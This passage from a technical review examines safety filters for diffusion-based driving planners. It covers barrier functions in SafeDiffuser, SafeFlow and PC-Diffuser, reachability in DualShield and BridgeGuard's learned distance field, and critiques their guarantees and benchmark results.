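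A safety filter applies this rule while the vehicle moves. If the planner's input violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest input that satisfies the condition. Otherwise, it leaves the input unchanged.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving straight towards a stopped car, the margin is 6 metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The margin shrinks at the ego vehicle's speed, so the condition allows at most 6 metres per second. With 3 metres left, it allows at most 3 metres per second. A vehicle that follows the limit exactly slows down smoothly and never uses up the margin.

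The guarantee fails if no available input satisfies the condition. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, separately covers actuator limits and margins that the input affects only indirectly. A car has both problems, because its brakes have a maximum force and braking affects the distance to the car ahead only by changing its own speed.

### Barriers across denoising steps

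Before PC-Diffuser, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, applied barrier functions to the denoising process itself. They treat each point of the plan as if it were a vehicle, and the denoising steps as the time in which it moves. If $x_k$ is the $k$th point and $\nu_k$ is the rate at which denoising moves it, they require

$$\nabla h(x_k)^{\top}\nu_k+\epsilon\,\big(h(x_k)-\gamma\big)\ge 0$$

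at every denoising step, and they change the network's own movement as little as possible to achieve it. Sampling starts from noise, so many points begin on the wrong side of the limit, and the condition pulls them back at a rate that $\epsilon$ sets. The target is a small positive margin $\gamma$ because an exponential approach comes ever closer to its target without reaching it. With a suitable $\gamma$, Xiao and colleagues prove that every point of the finished plan has $h\ge 0$.

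The method can trap points of a plan on the wrong side of an obstacle. Once a point has entered the safe region there, the condition stops it from crossing to the side where the rest of the plan runs. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. In their maze test, every plan from the basic version had at least one trapped point. Two variants that loosen the limit early in denoising reduced the share of plans with trapped points to 46 and 47 per cent.

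Traps reveal a deeper problem, which is that the condition applies to each point separately. A plan can therefore pass the check even if no car could drive it. For example, one point might be a metre to the left of a crate and the next, a tenth of a second later, a metre to the right. Both points are safe, but a car could get from one to the other only by moving sideways through the crate at 20 metres per second.

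SafeFlow, from *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), applies a related rule to flow matching, which turns noise into a plan by following a learned velocity field, without adding fresh noise along the way. If a point is still unsafe, the weight on the margin grows without limit as sampling nears its end. With a weight of $2/(1-t)$, for example, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, a point that starts one metre inside an obstacle must be within 25 centimetres of the edge at $t = 0.5$ and within one centimetre at $t = 0.9$. All 1,000 of SafeFlow's simulated navigation plans avoided the obstacles, compared with 5 to 16 per cent for the three versions of SafeDiffuser and 11 per cent for a planner with no safety method.

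Dai and colleagues object that barrier theory assumes a safe starting state, which random noise is not. This is only partly fair to SafeDiffuser, whose condition is designed to bring unsafe points into the safe set. The objection applies better to the first version of the SafeDiffuser paper (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which had no $\gamma$ and showed only that unsafe points approach the limit.

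The more serious objection, that the barrier holds across denoising steps and not over time on the road, also applies to SafeFlow. Xiao and colleagues say that they enforce the barrier along the diffusion process instead of the robot's motion, and in 2023 they listed the gap between planning and control as a shortcoming. Yang, Jang and Han (2025) point out in *SafeFlowMatcher* that such corrections act on unfinished samples that no robot executes. They generate the whole path first and correct it afterwards, but still treat each point separately.

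Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, measured the gap between planned and executed motion on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on its torso height. SafeDiffuser's plans passed the barrier check, but the executed motion had a violation rate of 85 per cent. The rate for SafeFlowMatcher was 99 per cent. The gap should be smaller in driving, because a car is much easier to keep on its planned path than a hopping robot. But the test shows that certifying a plan does not guarantee that the motion will be safe.

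### From waypoints to a safe speed

PC-Diffuser simulates driving the planned trajectory and applies the barrier over the time of that drive. At each denoising step, it corrects the network's current estimate of the clean trajectory rather than the noisy trajectory.

The margin is the distance between vehicles, and the way to measure it matters in traffic. If two cars, each five metres long and two metres wide, pass each other in lanes whose centres are 3.5 metres apart, a margin based on circles that each cover a whole car would indicate a collision, because each circle has a radius of 2.7 metres. Ku and Lyu instead draw a line along the middle of each car from rear to front. The margin is the shortest distance between the two lines minus a safe distance, which covers half the width of each car, so the two passing cars have a margin of 1.5 metres. This is the capsule distance, because all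 points within a fixed distance of a line form a capsule. For a car directly ahead, the margin reaches zero when the bumpers are still two metres apart.

The capsule distance changes smoothly except when the two lines have more than one closest pair of points, as with two parallel cars side by side. Ku and Lyu set this case aside as unusual, although cars in neighbouring lanes are nearly parallel most of the time. When they are, a tiny change of heading can move the closest point from one end of the car to the other. This probably has little effect on the filter on a straight road, because the heading term in the margin's rate of change is zero unless the car is turning.

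Next, a tracking controller turns the planned points into steering and acceleration commands, and a simple vehicle model with one steered front wheel and one rear wheel predicts the resulting motion. The filter works through this drive one time step at a time. It keeps the steering command and looks only at speed. With the steering angle $\delta$ fixed, Ku and Lyu write the rate of change of the margin as

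$$\dot h=c\,v,\qquad c=\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\cos\theta+\frac{\partial h}{\partial y}\sin\theta+\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\tan\delta}{L},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now the car's position, $\theta$ is its heading, $v$ its speed and $L$ the distance between its axles. The factor $c$ is $-1$ when the car drives straight at the other vehicle, $0$ when it moves neither closer nor farther away, and positive when it moves away. The filter picks the speed closest to the planned speed $v_{\text{nom}}$ that satisfies $c\,v\ge-\alpha h$ for every relevant neighbour. With only one number to choose, and all margins positive, the answer is

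$$v^*=\min\Big(v_{\text{nom}},\ \min_{j:\,c_j<0}\frac{\alpha h_j}{|c_j|}\Big).$$

In the example of the stopped car, a planned speed of 10 metres per second becomes 6. If the moving car approached at an angle that made $c=-0.5$, the filter would allow up to 12 metres per second and leave the plan unchanged.

Ku and Lyu fix the steering so that the corrected plan stays on the path the network generated, close to the driving the network learned. A filter that can also steer might avoid one car by swerving into the path of another. But with the steering fixed, PC-Diffuser cannot steer around an obstacle that appears too late for braking.

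Finally, the software replaces the network's clean estimate with the corrected trajectory, recalculates the implied noise and continues denoising. The network can then adapt the rest of the plan to the lower speed. To avoid needless braking, the filter considers only neighbours whose forecast path brings the margin below a threshold at some point in the plan. A neighbour that enters this group stays in it for the remaining denoising steps.

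### Braking limits

Ku and Lyu first write the filter so that it chooses an acceleration within a set limit. But the margin depends only on the vehicles' positions and headings, so its rate of change depends on current speed but not acceleration. The filter's choice of acceleration therefore has no immediate effect on that rate. Jang and colleagues describe the same problem in discrete time, where an acceleration changes the speed in the next step but the position only in the step after that.

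A high-order barrier function solves this by applying the rule twice. In the stopped-car example, the first rule allows a speed of $\alpha h$. The second limits how fast the actual speed may close in on the allowed one:

$$a\le-\alpha v+\alpha_2(\alpha h-v).$$

With both constants at 1 per second and a margin of 6 metres, a car at 3 metres per second may not accelerate, and a car at 5 metres per second must brake at 4 metres per second squared, so the car starts braking before it reaches the first limit.

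PC-Diffuser avoids this extra step by treating speed as a value the software sets directly. It then computes the acceleration as $(v^*-v)/\Delta t$, and the speed version of the filter has no acceleration limit. If a car at 10 metres per second has a margin of 6 metres, the filter sets its speed to 6 metres per second for the next step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, that means braking at 40 metres per second squared, which no road car can do. At a hard but realistic 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it would overshoot the margin by 25 centimetres, though the safe distance built into the margin would still leave 1.75 metres between the bumpers.

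The mismatch gets worse at higher speeds. A car that follows the limit $v=\alpha h$ exactly has to brake at $\alpha v$. With $\alpha=1$ per second, that is 6 m/s² at 6 m/s, which is hard braking, but 20 m/s² at 20 m/s. The condition would allow a car to travel at 20 m/s with a margin of 20 m, although stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 25 m. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.4 per second would fix this case but require a margin of 50 m.

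Including the braking distance in the margin avoids the conflict. If $d$ is the distance to a stopped obstacle and $b$ the strongest braking available, $h=d-v^2/(2b)$ stays constant under full braking, so braking always satisfies the condition. By this measure, the car at 10 metres per second with 6 metres left is already unsafe, and no filter can make it safe. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses the same difficulty for control limits that change over time, and applies its method to adaptive cruise control.

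Jang and colleagues use a high-order barrier to filter the control that the robot applies, and had no violations on Hopper. But they did not prove that a permitted input always exists. In their largest maze, the filter occasionally found none, and a few runs broke the limit. On one track of a car-racing simulator, the filter lowered the violation rate from 97 to 20 per cent.

### The feasibility theorem and moving traffic

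Ku and Lyu prove that their speed condition, $c\,v\ge-\alpha h$, always has a solution while the margin $h$ is zero or positive. If $c$ is zero or positive, every forward speed satisfies it. If $c$ is negative, a speed of zero satisfies it, because the left side is then zero and the right side is not positive. Stopping also satisfies the condition for all neighbours at once. They conclude that if a car starts with a positive margin and follows the filter, its margin stays positive.

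This is correct if the other vehicle is parked. The margin depends on both vehicles' positions, however, and the printed rate of change covers only the ego vehicle's motion. The full expression is

$$\dot h=c\,v+w,$$

where $w$ is the rate at which the neighbour's own motion changes the margin. Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped and a car comes towards it at 5 metres per second with a margin of 3 metres. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the margin may shrink by at most 3 metres per second, but it shrinks by 5 and is gone in 0.6 seconds. The printed formula gives a rate of zero and counts the situation as safe. No forward speed would satisfy the full condition, since driving on only closes the gap faster. Stopping is enough only if $w\ge-\alpha h$, which depends on the other driver.

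The missing term makes the filter too cautious when the neighbour is moving away. If the ego vehicle follows another car with 6 metres of margin, both at 10 metres per second, the margin is constant. With $\alpha=1$, the filter still cuts the ego vehicle's speed to 6 metres per second, as if the car ahead were parked. In steady traffic it therefore enforces a gap of $1/\alpha$ seconds. This rule is sensible with $\alpha=1$ and probably prevents many rear-end collisions, but it isn't the rule the theorem describes.

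The term is standard elsewhere. The car-following model in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) sets the gap's rate of change to the lead car's speed minus the following car's, and also includes the lead car's acceleration. In *Dynamic High-Order Control Barrier Functions with Diffuser for Safety-Critical Trajectory Planning*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) warn that barrier functions designed for fixed obstacles can be overly conservative or unsafe in traffic. Their planner for intersections without signals combines a diffusion model with a high-order barrier function that adjusts to the movement of surrounding vehicles.

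The rest of PC-Diffuser partly makes up for the omission. As the filter steps through the simulated drive, it moves each neighbour along its forecast path and recalculates the margin. The permitted speed therefore falls as another car gets closer, but the filter responds to the car's position, not its speed of approach. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by a metre in each 0.1-second step, which the condition does not account for.

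Ku and Lyu's implementation also uses slack variables, which let the filter violate the condition when the solver cannot meet it. Their ablation study reports how often these variables became active. They are needed because once the margin is negative and the car is still approaching, no forward speed satisfies the condition, and the solver would return no solution without slack. The formulas behind the theorem contain no slack variables, so the guarantee does not hold for every plan the software produces.

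The filter also relies on Diffusion Planner's own forecasts of the neighbours' paths, so errors in those forecasts carry over to its safety check. It uses the same forecasts to choose which neighbours to check, so it may leave out a mispredicted car. Even a correct theorem would cover only the predicted traffic.

The tests were also easy on this point, because Ku and Lyu used nuPlan's reactive traffic. A car in that traffic brakes when it approaches a stopped ego vehicle in its own lane, which provides the safety that the formula lacks. Replayed traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle, so it would have been a harder test of a filter that can only slow down.

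### Results on 68 scenarios with a collision

Ku and Lyu ran PC-Diffuser and several alternatives on all 68 Val14 scenarios in which Diffusion Planner collided. They used nuPlan's usual score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Method | Collision rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Guidance with a distance penalty | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic version | 81.43% | 0.10 |
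| SafeDiffuser, relaxed version | 78.57% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying version | 88.57% | 0.07 |
| MPC-CBF | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

MPC-CBF plans the controls for several future steps at once, with a barrier condition at each step. In an example scene, the ego vehicle must turn left across two oncoming cars. It collides when using Diffusion Planner or guidance, and swerves into the oncoming lane when using MPC-CBF. SafeDiffuser produces a path that no car could drive. With PC-Diffuser, the vehicle waits for the oncoming cars and then turns.

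A rate of 10.29 per cent corresponds to 7 of 68 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 5 to 20 per cent, far below the rate for every alternative. The alternatives' rates do not correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 68, or of runs out of 136 if each scenario ran twice. They do fit 140 runs, which would be 70 scenarios run twice, so Ku and Lyu may have tested the alternatives on a slightly different set. Two extra scenarios could not explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

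SafeDiffuser's poor results support the objection to applying barriers across denoising steps. MPC-CBF's result is harder to explain because that method, like PC-Diffuser, applies its barrier over road time. Ku and Lyu note that MPC-CBF's optimisation problem is often non-convex and difficult to solve reliably. The results could depend as much on how well they tuned each alternative as on the idea behind it.

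### The effect of choosing scenarios by their crashes

Diffusion Planner's collision rate is 100 per cent because the set includes only scenarios in which it had already crashed. If it crashes in a scene on half its runs, a second run of the same planner would avoid the crash half the time. A fair baseline would be a second run of Diffusion Planner on the same 68 scenarios with new random noise, which the comparison lacks. The distortion is probably small, because the weakest alternative still crashed in 88.57 per cent of runs. This suggests that a new run alone would avoid few of the crashes, although a bad safety method can also cause crashes of its own.

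Because of the selection, the set also cannot reveal crashes that the filter causes in scenes where Diffusion Planner was safe. A car that brakes more often may block an intersection or stop in a crossing lane. Ku and Lyu give no collision rate for all of Val14, but their scores allow a rough check. PC-Diffuser raised the Val14 score from 0.83 to 0.88, and raising 68 of about 1,100 scenarios from 0 to 0.59 accounts for roughly 0.036 of that gain. Within rounding, the other scenarios therefore kept their average score or improved slightly, so the filter is unlikely to have caused many new crashes. However, ten new crashes would lower the overall score by only about 0.008, which gains elsewhere could hide.

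Even with no new crashes, seven collisions in Val14 would be one every 40 minutes of simulated driving. If the seven crashes scored zero, the 61 rescued drives averaged about 0.66, well below the Val14 average. The filter apparently turned many crashes into slow or otherwise flawed drives, which is still a large improvement.

PC-Diffuser raised the planner's score on Test14-hard from 0.69 to 0.78. Zheng and colleagues' rule-based post-processing improved the same planner more in reactive traffic, raising its score to 0.93 on Val14 and 0.82 on Test14-hard. Ku and Lyu leave such methods out of their comparison because the methods simulate several candidate plans or use nuPlan's traffic rule, which a car on a real road could not rely on. If this argument is right, PC-Diffuser's gain is more relevant, because its filter does not assume that other drivers follow the simulator's rule.

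### Where the improvement comes from, and its cost

Ku and Lyu also removed parts of PC-Diffuser one at a time and tested the rest on the 68 scenarios.

| Version | Collision rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |
| All neighbours in the filter | 11.76% | 0.47 |
| Correction only after the last denoising step | 16.91% | 0.47 |
| No tracking controller or vehicle model | 21.32% | 0.30 |

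The step that turns waypoints into drivable motion mattered most, which fits the argument that the barrier has to apply to the car's motion. Selecting which neighbouring vehicles the filter reacts to changed the collision rate by the equivalent of one scenario but raised the score by 0.12, because a filter that reacts to every vehicle brakes for cars that pose no risk.

The evidence is weaker for PC-Diffuser's central idea, which is to correct the plan at every denoising step. A single correction at the end prevents 83 per cent of the collisions. The rates suggest 136 runs, with 23 collisions for the single correction and 14 for the full method, and a difference of nine could be chance. The full method's higher score is some evidence that the network uses the early corrections to make a better plan. Slack variables also became active less often as denoising went on, and the full method's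 advantage over a single correction was larger over the whole drive (2.5 per cent) than at its start (0.65 per cent). Ku and Lyu infer that repeated correction steers the car into safer situations later.

The full method takes about five times as long as Diffusion Planner and makes about two plans a second. A single correction takes about 1.5 times as long as the base planner. The simulator can pause while the software computes, but a real car at 10 metres per second would travel five metres between plans, nearly the whole margin in the stopped-car example.

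## DualShield and worst-case reachability

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) bases its safety check on the worst that another driver could do within set limits, so the check works without a forecast of where the other cars will go. PC-Diffuser, which appeared two months later, relies on Diffusion Planner's forecast.

### When another driver can force a collision

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for working out from which relative positions, headings and speeds another driver could force a collision whatever the ego vehicle did. It treats the encounter as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to keep the cars apart and the other driver tries to make them hit. The result is a value function:

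$$V(x)=\max_{u}\,\min_{u_h}\,\min_{0\le\tau\le T}\; l\big(x(\tau)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the relative state of the two cars, and $l$ is a margin that is positive while they are apart. The ego vehicle's controls are $u$, the other driver's are $u_h$, and $T$ is the horizon. $V$ is the margin the ego vehicle can be sure of keeping for the next $T$ seconds. Where $V$ is zero or negative, the other driver can force a collision in that time.

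Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 metres per second behind a car travelling at 15, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes fully. The ego vehicle then needs 25 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 14.1, so over a long horizon $V$ is the gap minus 10.9 metres. If the gap is 12 metres, the ego vehicle can always avoid a crash by braking, but if it is 8 metres, the ego vehicle can only avoid a crash in the worst case by steering away.

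The software computes $V$ backwards in time on a grid of states. It starts with $V=l$ and repeatedly applies

$$V(x)\leftarrow\min\Big\{l(x),\;\max_u\min_{u_h}V(x')\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the state a moment later. Each pass extends the horizon by one moment. In many problems $V$ eventually stops changing, and it then covers any length of time. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, put the practical limit at about six.

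A simpler approach is to find everywhere the other car could go and keep the ego vehicle out of that region. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues explain in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) that this region grows with the horizon until the planner may have no path left. The calculation leaves out the ego vehicle's ability to react later to the other driver. The backward calculation includes those reactions, so it rules out fewer states.

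### Sampling plans from a cost

DualShield's planner has no trained network. It uses model-based diffusion, which Pan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Diffusion for Trajectory Optimization*, introduced for problems where the designer knows the equations of motion and can write down a cost. He and colleagues' constrained planner is of the same kind. The target distribution makes cheap plans likely:

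$$p(u)\propto e^{-J(u)/\beta},$$

where $u$ is now a whole sequence of controls, $J$ is its cost and $\beta$ is a temperature. At each denoising step, the planner draws 2,000 candidate sequences around the current noisy one. It simulates each with the vehicle model, computes its cost and takes a weighted mean:

$$\bar u=\frac{\sum_i u_i\,e^{-J(u_i)/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{-J(u_i)/\beta}},\qquad s(u_t)\approx\frac{\alpha_t\,\bar u-u_t}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

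The second formula is Diffusion Planner's score formula, with the weighted mean replacing the network's estimate of the clean trajectory. The candidates spread widely while the noise is high and narrowly near the end, so the search moves from broad to local.

This method does not need the gradient of the cost, so the cost can contain abrupt rules. Every candidate is also drivable according to the vehicle model, because the planner samples yaw rates and accelerations and computes positions from them. But the method has nothing that makes plans resemble human driving, so Yang and colleagues had to write and tune cost terms for reaching the new lane, staying within the road, driving in the right direction and not turning on the spot.

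Each plan covers five seconds in 50 time steps. The first plan takes 100 denoising steps. Each later plan takes five, starting from the previous plan with some noise added.

### One value function as penalty and filter

$V$ enters the planner first as a penalty with a fixed weight:

$$J=J_{\text{perf}}+w\sum_{k}\max\!\Big(0,\,-\min_j V(x_{j,k})\Big),\qquad w=10,$$

where $J_{\text{perf}}$ contains the driving terms and $x_{j,k}$ is the state relative to vehicle $j$ at step $k$. The penalty is zero until a candidate enters a state from which some driver could force a collision. To work out those future states, the planner assumes that the other cars keep their present velocity, so the penalty still depends on a forecast.

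The penalty is also weak. Yang and colleagues define the margin to another vehicle as the squared distance between the cars minus 0.36, so $V$ cannot fall below $-0.36$ and the penalty cannot exceed 3.6 per step. At the start of their test manoeuvre, the term for being in the wrong lane is about 39 per step, before it is multiplied by an overall weight that they do not report. They acknowledge that the planner may still give up some safety for performance.

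The second use of $V$ is as the margin in a barrier function. The filter takes the first control of the plan, $u_{\text{nom}}$, and solves

$$\min_{u,\;\varepsilon\ge0}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2+c\,\varepsilon^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \nabla V\cdot\big(f_0+G_A u\big)+\min_{u_h}\nabla V\cdot G_B u_h\;\ge\;-\alpha(V)-\varepsilon$$

for every neighbour. In the relative motion of the two cars, $f_0$ is the part that continues without any input, and $G_A$ and $G_B$ carry the two drivers' controls. The left side is the rate at which $V$ changes if the other driver makes the worst possible move. It includes the other car's motion, which PC-Diffuser's printed condition leaves out.

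This filter provides the safety guarantee. It uses only current positions, current speeds, and the assumed limits on the other driver, so a wrong forecast does not affect it. The penalty makes the plan less likely to need correction.

### What weakens the guarantee

As in PC-Diffuser, the guarantee no longer holds whenever the filter has to use slack. The weight $c$ on the slack variable $\varepsilon$ is $10^8$, so the filter uses slack only when no permitted control satisfies every condition.

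Such moments can arise because Yang and colleagues compute $V$ over only one second. In the two-car example with an 8-metre gap, the gap shrinks by 5 metres in the first second even if both cars brake fully, so the one-second $V$ is 3 metres and the state counts as safe. With $\alpha(V)=V$ per second, $V$ may shrink by at most 3 metres per second, but it shrinks by 5 under full braking, so no braking satisfies the condition. The filter then uses slack to relax the condition, and if both cars continue to brake fully, they collide after 1.6 seconds.

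*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which introduced this type of filter, adds a term for how the value function changes as the remaining time runs out. With this term, the guarantee covers only the chosen period. DualShield's printed condition lacks the term, so its proof would require a $V$ that has stopped changing with the horizon. It is doubtful that $V$ settles within one second. In the tutorial by Wang and colleagues, a model car with the same acceleration limits as DualShield's needed a horizon of five seconds, although it had to avoid track boundaries rather than other cars. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) uses three seconds for a pair of cars.

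In DualShield's tests, the ego vehicle starts at 0.5 metres per second and can stop in half a second. Crossing a 1.5-metre lane takes about 1.3 seconds at full acceleration, so a one-second horizon can be too short to reveal an approaching car that the vehicle no longer has time to avoid.

### The U-turn tests

Yang and colleagues tested one manoeuvre, a U-turn across oncoming traffic with no traffic light, in a quarter-scale simulation. The scene contains two other cars and 20 fixed obstacles that mark the lane dividers. The filter accounts for both cars and the three nearest obstacles.

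Each other car behaves in one of three ways, chosen at random. A cooperative driver follows the IDM rule and yields when the ego vehicle is ahead. An oblivious driver keeps a steady speed, and an adversarial driver accelerates as hard as the limits allow to get through first. The planners receive no information about which type they face.

The comparison includes three other methods. Model-based diffusion uses the same sampler with a penalty on distance. Nonlinear model predictive control (MPC) optimises the controls by following gradients. DualGuard-MPPI (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) samples small random changes to its previous plan and uses $V$ to keep both the samples and the final control safe.

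| Method | Success | Collisions | Time to complete | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based diffusion | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 0.41 s |
| Nonlinear MPC | 0% | 0% | – | 0.38 s |
| DualGuard-MPPI | 80% | 0% | 7.39 s | 0.24 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 0.78 s |

Nonlinear MPC never collided because it never completed the turn. Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to a local minimum. DualShield finished almost as fast as plain diffusion and had no collisions.

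The 100 trials consist of ten runs in each of ten random scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would. All ten collisions of plain diffusion could come from a single scenario. At 95 per cent confidence, 100 trials without a collision would rule out collision rates above 3 per cent if the trials were independent, but only rates above 26 per cent if runs of the same scenario always ended the same way.

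The tests also don't show which use of $V$ prevented the collisions, because DualShield differs from plain diffusion in both its penalty and its filter, and Yang and colleagues did not test either one alone. The comparison with DualGuard may also be unfair. The original DualGuard, by Borquez and colleagues, replaces each unsafe control in a sample with a safe one so that every sample remains useful, and relies on a $V$ that has settled. Yang and colleagues describe their version as rejecting unsafe samples, and it uses the one-second $V$.

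Every simulated driver stayed within the limits that $V$ assumes, which are an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a turning rate of 10 degrees per second. The ego vehicle's turning limit is 60 degrees per second. At full size and with unchanged timing, the acceleration limit corresponds to braking at 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a real car can do. The turning rate limits a driver at 8 metres per second to a sideways acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared, roughly a fifth of what dry tyres allow. The 2020 study with the three-second horizon instead assumed that the other cars were more agile than the ego vehicle.

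### Too cautious to proceed

Planning for the worst case protects against drivers who behave unexpectedly. Leung and colleagues tested this approach on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with a car beside it within a short distance. Their controller checked a stored $V$ 100 times a second and avoided collisions even when the other car made dangerous moves, including deliberate attempts to hit it.

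Worst-case reachability treats other drivers as if they were trying to crash, but most are not. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) warn in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* that this assumption can badly hinder normal driving. They sort the other car's likely behaviour into modes, such as turning left or right, and compute a less cautious $V$ for each. Hu (2026) describes in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* a filter that updates its estimate of a person's intentions during the encounter and stops guarding against actions that have become unlikely. Both methods make safety depend on a prediction again. In Hu's simulated road crossing, an adversarial pedestrian learned to move in ways that kept the car's estimate uncertain.

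Yang and colleagues keep the worst-case assumption and rely on the penalty to prevent excessive caution. Because the planner avoids states where the filter would have to intervene, it can choose a safe and quick manoeuvre. In their examples, the ego vehicle merges assertively when both drivers cooperate and waits when both are adversarial. With two oncoming cars, DualShield finished in 4.7 seconds, against 7.39 for DualGuard-MPPI, which suggests that the penalty does limit caution in that setting. The short horizon may also help, since $V$ stays positive when any danger is more than a second away. Yang and colleagues did not test a steady stream of traffic, in which a cautious car might never find a gap.

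### Many vehicles at once

Yang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for $V$ by solving the problem for one pair of cars in relative coordinates. The resulting table has five variables and about 41 million grid cells, and takes three hours to compute before the car drives. The planner then looks up the same table for each neighbour. A joint table for two neighbours would need nine variables and, at the same resolution, about 200 trillion cells, or 840 terabytes at four bytes per cell.

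An ego vehicle that is safe from each car separately may not be safe from all of them together. For example, it could escape a braking car ahead or an accelerating car behind, but perhaps not both at once. *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses this case to show that a safe strategy may not exist. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, note that finding such states without solving the joint problem remains an open question. They train robots to avoid close encounters with more than one other robot at a time. In the example above, DualShield's conditions for the two cars would conflict and its filter would have to use slack.

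The lookups are slow as well. With 2,000 candidates, 50 time steps, five denoising steps and two cars, each plan needs about a million lookups. Yang and colleagues say these are the main reason a plan takes 0.78 seconds, nearly eight times the 0.1-second control interval. In that time, one of their quarter-scale cars moving at 2 metres per second travels more than its own length. Yang and colleagues expect parallel sampling on a graphics processor and batched lookups to reduce the time, but give no measurements.

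For the longer term, they propose using reinforcement learning to approximate $V$ while driving, instead of using a stored table. Learned versions can handle far more variables, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) tests one on problems with 40 and 80 variables. However, Jang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a network can err in either direction, so it may label an unsafe state as safe without warning. They design their network so that its remaining errors make it too cautious.

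Another remedy is to test the learned safe set by simulation. Hu describes a method that starts many simulated runs from random states inside the set and counts the failures. If about 2,300 runs all end safely, one can conclude, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of error, that fewer than 1 per cent of starts in the set lead to a crash. That bound applies only to the simulated drivers and to the way the test picks its starting states, so it is weaker than a guarantee of safety against every move another driver could make.

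## BridgeGuard and its learned distance field

BridgeGuard, which researchers at Bosch Research and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in October 2026, trains a separate network to recognise dangerous places from processed sensor data. During denoising, the network's output pushes the plan away from those places, with a weight that grows on a preset schedule as the noise disappears. The planner needs no retraining. PC-Diffuser and DualShield instead calculate their safety margins from the exact positions of other cars, which a simulator supplies but a real car has to estimate from its sensors.

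### The planner underneath

*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the correction to two diffusion planners that use camera and laser-scanner data. One is an adapted version of DiffusionDrive, and the other comes from *BridgeDrive* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Like DiffusionDrive, BridgeDrive starts denoising from an anchor (a template trajectory). A classifier picks the most suitable of 60 anchors for the scene, and 20 denoising steps turn it into a plan. Training uses the mixture

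$$x_t=a_t\,y+b_t\,x_0+c_t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the anchor nearest to the recorded trajectory $x_0$. At the highest noise level the mixture equals the anchor, and at $t=0$ it equals the recording. Mathematicians call a random process with both ends fixed a bridge. DiffusionDrive's network instead learns to recover the human trajectory from an anchor with noise added. Liu and colleagues object that its denoising therefore does not reverse the process that added the noise.

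BridgeDrive's plan consists of ten points about a metre apart and a single target speed. Liu and colleagues also tested a variant whose points marked where the car should be at fixed times, so their spacing encoded the speed. It succeeded on 59.90 per cent of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 74.99 per cent for the version with a separate speed. Keeping the speed separate also lets BridgeGuard change the path without changing the speed.

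### A distance that is zero for safe plans

Qiu and colleagues define the safe set $\Omega$ as the plans in which every point lies outside every obstacle's footprint at the moment the car would reach that point. The distance function $\ell$ is zero for plans in $\Omega$ and positive for all others, much like a clipped constraint function. Each footprint is an eighth-order superellipse, which is close to a rectangle with rounded corners:

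$$\Big|\frac{u}{a}\Big|^8+\Big|\frac{v}{b}\Big|^8\le 1.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the positions along and across the obstacle, measured from its centre, and $a$ and $b$ are its half-length and half-width.

The footprint has no added safety margin, and the definition treats the ego vehicle as a point. If a parked car is two metres wide, a planned point 1.1 metres from its centre line counts as safe. An ego vehicle of the same width, centred on that point, would overlap the parked car by 0.9 metres. The smoothness of the learned field may push such a path further out, but the training labels do not require it. The labels come only from annotated obstacles, so this part of the system has no information about red lights or the edge of the road.

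The check covers only the next half-second, in which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels five metres. The software uses the path and target speed to calculate the car's position at evenly spaced moments in that period. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared moves half a metre sideways in that time, so the correction can turn a glancing contact into a near miss but starts too late for most larger manoeuvres.

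### A weight that grows as the noise disappears

The method of enforcing the safe set comes from Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Generative Modeling with Manually Bridged Diffusion Models*. They add the negative gradient of the distance to the score:

$$s^{\Omega}(x,t)=s_\theta(x,t)-\gamma(t)\,\nabla_x\ell(x).$$

The weight $\gamma(t)$ is close to zero at the start of denoising and grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero. The added term is called a manual bridge because it is meant to make the process end inside a chosen set. It differs from BridgeDrive's bridge, which links an anchor to a trajectory.

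The modified score belongs to the distribution

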